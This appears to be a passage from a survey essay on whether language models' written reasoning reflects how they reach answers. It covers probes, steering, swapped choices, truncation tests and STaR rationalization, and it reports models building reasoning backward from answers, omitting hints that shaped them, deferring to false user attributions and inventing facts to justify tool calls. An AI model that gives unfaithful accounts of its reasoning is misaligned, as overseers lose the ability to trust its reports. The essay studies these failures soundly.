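Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, tested verifiers on solutions, knowing how each had been produced. They trained models on problems in which the question number was secretly the answer. If a model got a problem right with this hint and wrong without it, they classed its reasoning as a shortcut. They then gave two leading verifiers right and wrong solutions that relied on the hint, and right and wrong solutions that didn't, in equal numbers of each. In maths, the share of accepted solutions with correct answers was 9.4 percentage points higher than the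 share with faithful reasoning. In programming, the difference was 7.15 points.

Zhang and colleagues take this gap as a sign that shortcut reasoning misleads verifiers. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because a small gap can mean that a verifier is bad at judging answers. In such a mix, a verifier that recognised every correct answer but couldn't detect the hint would have a gap of 50 points, while one that accepted solutions at random would have none. The verifiers accepted more faithful solutions when Zhang and colleagues attached a warning to suspicious ones, but the warning relied on measurements of the generator's confidence as it reasoned, which the verifiers couldn't get from the text.

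Selection also makes the returned reasoning look better than the generator's usual work. If 1% of wrong solutions are persuasive enough to fool the verifier, the chance of getting at least one of them is about 10% among ten independent wrong solutions and 98% among 400. Cobbe and colleagues saw a related effect with their smaller model, whose accuracy rose as it generated up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find solutions that fool the verifier.

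A user who sees only the winning solution can't tell whether it was typical or the one persuasive attempt in 400. It would help to show how many solutions the generator wrote, how many reached the same answer, and the score of the best rival solution. That would give a good account of the system's choice, but the generator's choice would still need a different kind of test.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a method that treats the written reasoning as a program. It applies the same steps to a changed question, predicts the answer, and compares the prediction with the model's answer. For example, the reasoning behind the wrong answer to the firefighters' problem subtracts 2,100 from 6,300 and divides the result by 700, which gives 6. If the goal rises to $7,000, the same steps give 7. A model that answers 7 is behaving as its reasoning implies, even though the right answer is 10.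 If it answers 10, it must have done something else, and its earlier reasoning is a poor guide to how it handles such problems.

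## What do models say when the answer comes first?

A verifier's score doesn't show why the generator gave its answer, so people often ask the generator. In answer-first prompting, a developer instructs a language model to give its answer and then its reasons, usually with a few examples in that order. Users do something similar when they ask a model why it gave a reply.

In Sun's formal description of this arrangement, different models can produce the answer and the explanation. In that case, the explaining model has only the question and the answer, and can't see how the first model got from one to the other. A single model that produces both may have more information to work from.

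### How a later explanation could still be accurate

An explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, but it might still report the cause correctly. A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes, and it can use them when writing later tokens. Suppose it called a hotel review fake because of the double spaces. Most of the results that led to that verdict are still available when the model explains it, so they could also lead it to write "there are two spaces after every full stop". Stored results can reveal a lot about a decision. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports that simple probes can read a model's answer from its internal activity before it has written any reasoning.

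But the verdict is also in the text, so a model can defend "deceptive" by reading that word and looking for things in the review that fit it. A stranger could do this just as well. Like the blogger nostalgebraist, Lanham and colleagues (2023) hold in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that the order of reasoning and conclusion doesn't by itself settle whether the reasoning is faithful. They add that reasoning produced before the conclusion has fewer ways to go wrong.

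A model's explanation of its own answer will usually support that answer, whether the explanation draws on the stored results or on the visible word. To find out which one matters, researchers have to make the two differ, for example by putting a different answer in the text.

### Changing only the order

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022), which introduced the method, included an early test of whether the order of reasoning and answer matters. Wei and colleagues showed models eight maths problems with worked solutions and then a new problem. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the worked solutions raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of LaMDA, an older Google model, from 6.5% to 14.3%.

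When Wei and colleagues moved the reasoning in the worked solutions to after the answer, both models did about as well as with no reasoning at all. If the solutions had merely helped the models recall relevant knowledge, they should have helped wherever the reasoning appeared. Having the models write a row of dots before the answer, to give them more computation without any content, didn't help either.

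This is good evidence that PaLM's answers depended on its written steps when it wrote the steps first. It also casts doubt on whether the steps PaLM wrote after its answers show how it reached them. If it had already used such steps, its answers would probably have been correct much more often.

The order of answer and explanation matters less when a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning to reach an answer. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) compared the two orders on tasks such as deciding which sentence is absurd, "Pollutants cause pollution" or "Trees cause a lot of pollution". Explaining first did not make the explanations more faithful, perhaps because the models could do the tasks without reasoning in advance.

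In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested models that read pictures as well as text. Each model gave its answer and a short explanation in a single reply, and the instructions differed only in which came first. In one task, the model decided whether a picture supported a sentence, contradicted it, or did neither. In another, it matched captions to pictures that showed the same things in different relations.

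| Model and task | Score, explanation first | Score, answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL, contradictions | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1% |
| LLaVA, contradictions | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5% |
| Qwen-VL, matching caption 1 to a picture | 71.5 | 42.5 | 66.5% |
| Qwen-VL, matching caption 2 to a picture | 55.5 | 82.5 | 71.5% |
| LLaVA, matching caption 2 to a picture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 98.7% |

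(The scores for contradictions are F1 scores, which penalise both missed contradictions and false alarms. The others are percentages of correct answers.)

So the order can matter a lot, but neither order is reliably better. Part of the difference comes from the format of the replies. When Qwen-VL explained first, it more often gave replies that the scoring program couldn't read, such as its own caption when the task was to choose one.

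Liang and colleagues treat agreement between the two orders as a sign of faithfulness, arguing that if explanations reflect how a model decides, moving them shouldn't change its answers. I don't think that follows, because an explanation that comes first and guides the model should change some of its answers, as PaLM's did. Agreement can also come from a bias that no explanation mentions. LLaVA gave the same answer in both orders 98.7% of the time on the last task because it nearly always chose the first picture, and the correct picture was always the second.

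Liang and colleagues also trained the models on examples in both orders. Qwen-VL then scored 87.4 and 88.4 on contradictions, and its answers agreed 93.5% of the time. It may have learned to give more faithful explanations, or to spot contradictions without needing an explanation. We can't tell which from the agreement rate.

### The same answer with broken reasoning

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) put the answer before the reasoning so that they could disturb the reasoning separately from the answer. When reasoning comes first, an error in it tends to spread to the answer.

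Their method, MATCHA, starts with a question that the model answers correctly. It inserts random tokens, about one for every five in the question, and then replaces some of them to maximise

L = L_c − λ × L_a

where L_c measures how much the model's predictions for the reasoning change, L_a measures how much its predictions for the answer change, and λ balances the two according to their length. A language model rejects replacements that alter the meaning of the question. Another, GPT-3.5-turbo, judges whether the new reasoning is wrong.

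In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. MATCHA added nonsense to the question, including "amps-bal". A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 still answered 16, but its reasoning then counted Amps-bal as a fourth child with 2 balloons and reached 18. It continued, "Wait, hold on," and noted that "the answer given" was 16. The model treated its own answer like a figure supplied by someone else.

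The table shows what happened to the questions each model originally answered correctly, averaged over two sets of maths problems and one set of common-sense questions.

| Model | Right answer, sound reasoning | Right answer, wrong reasoning | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 56.1% | 13.7% | 30.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 11.9% | 42.1% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.6% | 11.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.1% | 3.7% | 42.2% |
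| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 42.2% | 11.1% | 46.7% |

When the answer stayed right, the reasoning was wrong about a fifth of the time for four of the models and 6% of the time for Qwen. A second version of MATCHA leaves the words unchanged but slightly changes the numbers that represent them inside the model. It produced right answers with wrong reasoning in 5.8% to 15.2% of cases on average, and in 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1-7B on the common-sense questions. Some of the altered questions also led GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to give right answers with wrong reasoning, although Jiang and colleagues had designed them for the smaller models.

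Jiang and colleagues conclude that answers and reasoning are only loosely connected. The experiment does show that something other than the written derivation can keep an answer right. But much of the damage to the reasoning may come from having any nonsense in the question. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, inserting random tokens gave right answers with wrong reasoning 10.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the full method, which chooses the tokens carefully. Noise could also garble an explanation that would otherwise have reported the true cause. Where the reasoning stayed sound, it may still have played no part in how the model got the answer.

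### When someone swaps the choice

Psychologists have long compared people's explanations with causes that the experimenters controlled. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. Instead, they described differences between the pairs.

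Those people had at least made the choice they were explaining. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they often gave detailed, confident reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

Wu repeated this with 50 people who compared two chatbot replies and picked the better one, a common task in AI development. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of these choices, they saw the reply they had rejected, labeled "You selected this response as the better one", and were asked to justify choosing it. People failed to report 91% of the swaps.

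One person had chosen a reply that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed a reply that wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the person praised its "specific and accurate information". This was not the most common reaction. Wu used language models to sort the 200 justifications by content, then checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
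|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen reply | 9.0% |
| Reasons that fit the reply they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fit the swapped reply | 21.0% |
| Vague praise that could fit either | 35.5% |

Of the justifications that were specific enough to trace and came from people who didn't object, 62% were about the original choice. The people who wrote these evidently remembered some of what they had read, even though the page told them they had chosen something else. That doesn't show that they remembered why they had made their original choice.

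The 91% figure may also overstate how often people missed the swaps. Nine participants reported none of their swaps at the time but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. The choices were often close, too. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, so many may not have had a strong preference to defend.

Wu then asked fifteen language models to choose between two replies and explain their choice. He calmly credited each model with the opposite choice ("Great, so you preferred Response A") and asked for more detail. In an early trial, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false attribution it praised A because it "directly addresses the user's request". Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six did so between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time.

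The models had an advantage over the people because their original choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first answer with only a letter and no reasons, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. One model became less likely to accept it, and six rejected it nearly every time in both conditions.

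Wu infers that some models only compare the new message with their earlier reasoning, while others go back to the two replies. But even without the reasons, the conversation contained the original letter, so a model could catch the error by comparing "A" with "B". DeepSeek-R1 may have noticed the error and gone along with the user anyway. This is plausible because, in Wu's test of social pressure, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time when the user correctly stated its choice but urged it to reconsider. The six models that stayed near perfect could read what they had chosen, which is much easier than knowing why they chose it.

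Seeing its own earlier answer also affects what a model decides next. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 3 to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. They then gave it a chance to change its answer, sometimes with advice that supposedly came from another model. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first choice and 32.5% of the time when "xx" replaced it. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by 21 percentage points on average. So when a model explains an answer it can see, even its confidence may differ from what it was when it chose.

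Models don't defend every answer attributed to them, however. In an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own. Models evidently reject a false answer more easily when the mistake is obvious.

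### A choice that was never made

In Shkolnikov's guessing game, the models had made no secret choice beforehand, and their explanations justified whichever option random sampling picked.

On its own, this result would be hard to interpret. The models may have been unable to answer questions about reasons at all, or the question may have pushed them to invent a reason. The question required a single sentence beginning "I chose index N because", so the models couldn't answer "I hadn't chosen anything yet".

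Shkolnikov therefore ran a control in which the instructions gave the models a secret choice, index 8, and added, "You chose it because it is an even-numbered option." When he asked the same question in the same format, the models gave that reason. They could report a reason when the text contained one, so the invented reasons in the first version can't be due only to the question or to a general inability to answer it. More likely, the models had no actual reason to report and wrote a suitable one.

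When Shkolnikov asked about the secret choice at several points in the game, the models' answers kept changing. The changes almost disappeared in the control, where the text contained a choice, so they are not evidence that the models forget their choices.

The evidence about explanations is less precise than the evidence about choices, because Shkolnikov doesn't give percentages for how often the models reported the supplied reason. A model might also come up with "It is even" on its own for option 8, whose value was 84. A stranger reason, such as "it was your grandmother's house number", would make a better test because a model would hardly ever invent it. Even then, the model could find the reason by reading the text. Introspection experiments test a harder case, in which researchers plant something in a model's internal state and leave it out of the text.

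### When a program changes the model's words

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) altered models' replies as the models wrote them. Each time a model wrote "the", a program replaced it with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 models with downloadable weights, using 100 factual questions and 101 replacements. Three other language models judged the replies by majority vote.

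Between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, depending on the model. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that a word had been substituted. Most replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word, though between 12% and 48% still gave the correct answer. One model began its answer about Australia's capital with "Canoeberra", then corrected it to "Canberra".

When the models did explain the odd word, they usually gave a harmless reason. When asked how many days are in a week, one model wrote "Rowboat", said it had meant to write "That's all!", and apologised. Another suggested that the user had made a typo. A third said it had been "trying to be playful". All three explanations were false, however reasonable they sounded, because Cetoli's program had caused the odd words.

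Cetoli had the models always write their most probable next word, so just before each swap the model's computation had favoured "the". A model that drew on the stored results of that computation could have reported that it had been about to write something else. Almost none did, but nobody had asked them to explain the odd words, and a typo is a sensible guess when there is no reason to suspect tampering.

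Cetoli also measured surprisal, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to a token. It rose after the swaps in all 19 models, by between 0.06 and 0.54 on average, making the following tokens up to 1.7 times less probable than in an unaltered reply. Cetoli takes this to show that every model registered the interference internally. But the models may have been reacting only to strange text, rather than detecting a change to their own, because "scarf" in the middle of a sentence would make the next words harder to predict whoever had written it.

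The size of this reaction also did not reliably predict what the models wrote. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise but remarked on the odd word in only 13% of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B remarked on it most often but had a rise of only 0.18. The tampering made accurate reports difficult, because the program kept replacing words while the model tried to describe the problem. One of the few models to mention a substitution could only write that "Lantern is replaced with lantern".

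## Can reasoning written before the answer still be built backward from it?

A model that reasons before answering still processes the whole question before it writes its first word, and that processing may already have determined the answer. Researchers look for signs of this by reading and changing the model's internal activity before it reasons, by rewording its questions, and by cutting its reasoning short.

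### Reading the answer in advance

In *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the model's internal activity at the final colon.

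The activity at each layer of a model is a long list of numbers, or vector. Cox and colleagues averaged these vectors over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

The result, w, points from the typical "no" state towards the typical "yes" state. A new question's score is the cosine of the angle between the model's activity and w, which measures how closely the two line up. This is called a difference-of-means probe. Its AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model later answers "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen one it later answers "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

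The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms and social acceptability. On sport it ranged from 0.808 to 0.961, with four of the five models above 0.9. On logical deduction it was only 0.688 to 0.878.

Cox and colleagues expected the logic puzzles to be different, because models often need written steps to solve them. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on these puzzles from 65.4% to 89.6%, but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. The pattern isn't exact, because reasoning added about as much accuracy on sport as on logic when averaged over the five models, yet the sport answers were much easier to predict in advance.

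### Knowing the answer and ignoring the derivation

A high AUC doesn't mean that the reasoning is just for show. A good maths student may recognise the answer to an exam question at once, and that first thought would predict the final answer almost perfectly. The student may still derive the answer honestly, ready to change it if the derivation comes out differently.

Telling this student apart from one who ignores the derivation requires changing the derivation. Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses for each model and task and altered the reasoning in two ways, replacing it with either an ellipsis or a slightly edited version that pointed to the wrong answer. The results for Gemma 2 9B show why both changes are useful.

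| Task | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

On anachronisms, the model could nearly always answer without its reasoning, but it usually followed wrong reasoning to a wrong answer, like the honest student who knows the answer early and still defers to the derivation. On social acceptability, it mostly kept its answer whatever the reasoning was. That looks more like ignoring the derivation, although a model that noticed the planted mistake and corrected for it would also keep its answer. On sport, half of the answers changed when the reasoning was removed, even though the probe had predicted them well, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model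 would give the same answer without reasoning.

The probe also can't show whether the early signal influences the answer. Cox and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activity as it writes:

x̃ = x + αw

Here x is the normal activity and α sets the strength and direction of the push, with positive values pushing towards "yes". A strong push in any direction can wreck a model's reasoning, and a model reduced to guessing would change half of its yes-or-no answers. So, for comparison, the researchers also pushed with random vectors of the same length at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in every combination of model and task. The difference was largest for the two biggest models, whose answers changed less under the random pushes.

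GPT-5-mini then judged the reasoning in cases where steering had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Sometimes the model had invented a premise. For example, one model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible. It wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and used this to reach the steered answer. In other cases the premises were true but didn't support the conclusion. One model was told that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand. It repeated that fact, then called the statement that limes were the cheapest "implausible".

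The limes example is the better evidence that an answer need not come from the reasoning written before it, since the written premises support the opposite answer. But Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token, including the final answer, so they may simply have pushed the model towards writing "no". Stopping the push before the answer would test this. Many of the steered responses were also muddled. In a random sample of 200, the judge found 47 with invented premises, 40 with unsupported conclusions and 108 with both faults.

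The results were weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, which OpenAI trained to reason at length. Its answers were hard to predict in advance except on anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even there. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models may depend more on what they write.

### Deciding to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the models began reasoning, probes could predict the decision with an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both sets of questions. The predictions became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end. The early and late predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed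 some decisions.

At the strongest settings, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the questions and the direction. A vector taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it couldn't play music. When steered towards using a tool, it noted the same problem but then reasoned that "the correct action is to set the volume to 100" and did so.

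Two other language models classified the steered responses. On one set of questions, their classifications matched in 58 cases in which Qwen3-4B had switched to calling a tool. In 53 of these, Qwen3-4B had justified the call with invented facts, settings or user wishes.

Esakkiraja and colleagues read this as rationalization of a decision already made, but one of their own comparisons complicates that reading. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, steering reversed 49% of its decisions to use a tool and 62% of its decisions not to use one. When it answered the same questions immediately, steering reversed only 18% and 29%. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, leaving it out shouldn't weaken the effect so much. Steering may have worked partly by changing the reasoning, which then changed the decision. Steering also continued while the model reasoned, so longer responses gave it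 more opportunities to affect the decision.

Other tool decisions differ in how early they form. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering could switch which tool a model called in 56% to 78% of the tool pairs tested, across eight models. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports that it was often possible to predict, before the reasoning, that a Qwen3 model would fail to make a necessary call. Needless calls were harder to predict that early. For Qwen3-4B, the average precision of those predictions, a score with a maximum of 1, was 0.083 at the end of the prompt and 0.676 at the end of the reasoning. The model evidently decided to make many of the needless calls while reasoning.

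### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also use the prompt to influence an answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions that influence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues used prompts that biased models towards particular answers. The models' explanations didn't reveal the source of the bias. Anthropic ran a similar study in 2025, adding hints to benchmark questions. According to Cox and colleagues, the models revealed that they had used a hint in less than 20% of samples.

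An omitted hint shows that the reasoning is incomplete, but not how the model produced it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced one case inside Claude using an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others. A user had suggested an answer to a difficult calculation. Claude worked back from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it, then presented the steps in the usual order. For example, if the last step is to multiply by 5 and the user suggests 4, the step before has to give 0.8. Someone checking only the multiplication would find nothing wrong. The case shows that reasoning can literally be built backward, but one example can't show how often this happens.

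### The same answer to opposite questions

Arcuschin and colleagues found contradictions without planting any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which one answer had to be yes and the other no. One pair asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, and whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, typically reasoning that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere. By the same reasoning, the answer to the second question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might persuade someone who saw only that question.

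For the main experiment, each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question, such as which of two books is longer, leaned towards yes or no by at least five points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

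The rates below come from the 2026 version of the study, which removed many ambiguous questions. Earlier versions reported rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
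| Llama 3.1 70B, before instruction training | 3.25% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of thinking | 0.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is weak evidence of how often current models do this. The lowest rate is partly explained by how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 1,024 tokens of thinking, failed to give a clear yes or no. This happened at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% when it had 64,000 tokens. With the larger budget, it sometimes made up reasons for an answer instead of declining to give one.

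Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the answer causes the reasoning or the reverse. Changing the order of a question might lead a model to recall different facts and reason forward from them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently didn't know when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* was released, and placed its release before or after another film's depending on the question.

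Differences in recall can't explain every unfaithful pair. Across the eight models with enough of these pairs to analyse, a median of 18% stated the same facts in both answers and differed only in the argument. The lean towards yes or no also exists before the reasoning starts. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe of the model's activity at that point accounted for about two thirds of the variation in this lean between types of question. The researchers didn't test whether changing that activity would change the answers, so the probe doesn't show that the early lean caused them.

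A correct answer can also come with reasoning that doesn't support it. One problem from the Putnam mathematics competition is to find every n for which positive integers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n above 1. The correct answer is n = 1, but one failed attempt can't establish that, so the model's confidence must have had another source.

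### Cutting the reasoning short

A simpler test needs no access to a model's internals. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model wrote the second half after reaching its conclusion.

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied this test to models from the Qwen3 and GPT-OSS families. For each question, they collected a series of answers from A₀, the model's answer without any reasoning, to Aₙ, its answer after all of it. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same throughout.

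| Task | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 87.3% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% | 56.1% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 74.7% |
| Maths questions with numerical answers | 19.4% | 9.9% |

In the study's headline result, Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. This result combines tasks on which the model almost never changed its answer with tasks on which it usually did, so a different mix of tasks would change it. Even on much harder tests, the models wrote between 32% and 67% of their reasoning after their answers had settled.

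Datta and colleagues call this later text potential "post-decision explanation". Some of it may be checking. A student who rechecks a proof and finds no mistake keeps the same answer, but would have changed it if they had found one. Replacing the later reasoning with text that points to a different answer could distinguish a check that found no mistake from text that had no influence, which cutting the reasoning short can't do.

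*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason not to treat a stable answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. Models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they had strong initial beliefs about the question. Unfaithful reasoning was more common when those beliefs were weak.

### Measuring whether the steps matter

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turn the truncation test into a score. Suppose the full reasoning has T tokens. Let p_k be the probability that the model gives to its final answer after only the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all of them. The causal importance of reasoning is

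CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(Bernoulli(p_k) ‖ Bernoulli(p_T))

where the sum runs from k = 1 to T. Bernoulli(p) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability p of yes, which here means giving the final answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical.

If the model gives its final answer a probability of 90% from the first token to the last, CIR is zero. If the probability is 25% for the first half of the reasoning and 90% for the second, the divergence is about 0.24 (using natural logarithms) in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.12. A low score means the model was close to its final answer almost from the start.

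Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning, measures what a reader could infer from the text. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient, since reasoning can pass with steps missing. The two measures can disagree because a clear derivation may have no effect on the answer, while vague notes may have a large one.

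Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks, rewarding only correct final answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17, and 18 tasks ended with a causal importance below 0.1. On a task of transforming a grid of numbers, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. On geometry problems, it wrote out more of the calculations, and causal importance and sufficiency both rose.

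They then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training it to reason, with accuracy about five percentage points higher on average. On tasks where either score had ended high, the model trained to reason did 18 points better. The model could therefore learn the task without reasoning where the reasoning had little measured influence, so the low scores weren't just a quirk of the formula.

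### Does the task need written steps?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared how two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, reasoned on recall questions and on harder ones. At successive points in the reasoning, a probe predicted the final answer from the model's internal activity. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the same reasoning as text and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated so far.

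On MMLU-Redux, whose exam questions mostly test recall, the probe could predict the answer long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between their rates of improvement. A value near zero means that the text revealed the answer about as fast as it formed inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

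Whether a task needs written steps also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 had less predictable answers at the start than the full model did. A small model may have to work out an answer that a large model can recall from memory.

A reconsideration, sudden realisation or reversal in the written reasoning is modest evidence that the model hasn't yet committed to an answer. DeepSeek-R1 wrote one in 2.0% of its steps when the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and in 4.5% of its steps otherwise.

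This fits the results on logic puzzles, tool choices and arithmetic. When a model can answer without written steps, its reasoning often has little influence on the answer, and a reader needs other evidence that the reasoning describes what caused it. If the model needs the steps to answer, they usually contribute to the answer, though not necessarily in the way they describe.

The type of task is only a rough guide to whether the reasoning affected a particular answer. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence from the start. On another question from the same set, about what a line of code would print in Python 3, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At the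 38th step, the model wrote about a difference between the two versions, and both its reasoning and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

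## What happens when training supplies the answer or rewards the explanation?

How a model reasons depends partly on the reasoning in its training data. Developers usually have many more questions with known answers than questions with worked solutions, and paying people to write solutions is expensive. A cheaper option is to have a model write the reasoning, giving it the answer if necessary.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a training loop, starting with a few worked examples and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

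1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each training question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that reached the right answer.
3. The model retries the questions it got wrong, this time with the right answer marked in the prompt. The program keeps the new reasoning if it ends in that answer.
4. The researchers remove the hints, train a fresh copy of the original model on all the reasoning they kept, and repeat the process with the new model.

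In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the prompt marks "grocery cart" as correct, so the model only has to argue for that answer. Zelikman and colleagues call this third step "rationalization". Without rationalization, the loop eventually stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it can't solve. With the hint removed, the training example looks as if the model had worked out the answer unaided.

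On common-sense questions with five options, GPT-J scored 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% after the loop without hints, and 72.5% after the loop with hints. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on answers. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, hints made little difference (10.7% with them, 10.1% without) and added reasoning for only 0.5% of the training questions.

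The program checks only the final answer. On a five-option question, a guess is right a fifth of the time, however bad the reasoning. Some of the reasoning that accompanied correct answers merely asserted that the chosen option had the property the question asked for. Zelikman and colleagues leave open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning.

### When showing the answer would change nothing

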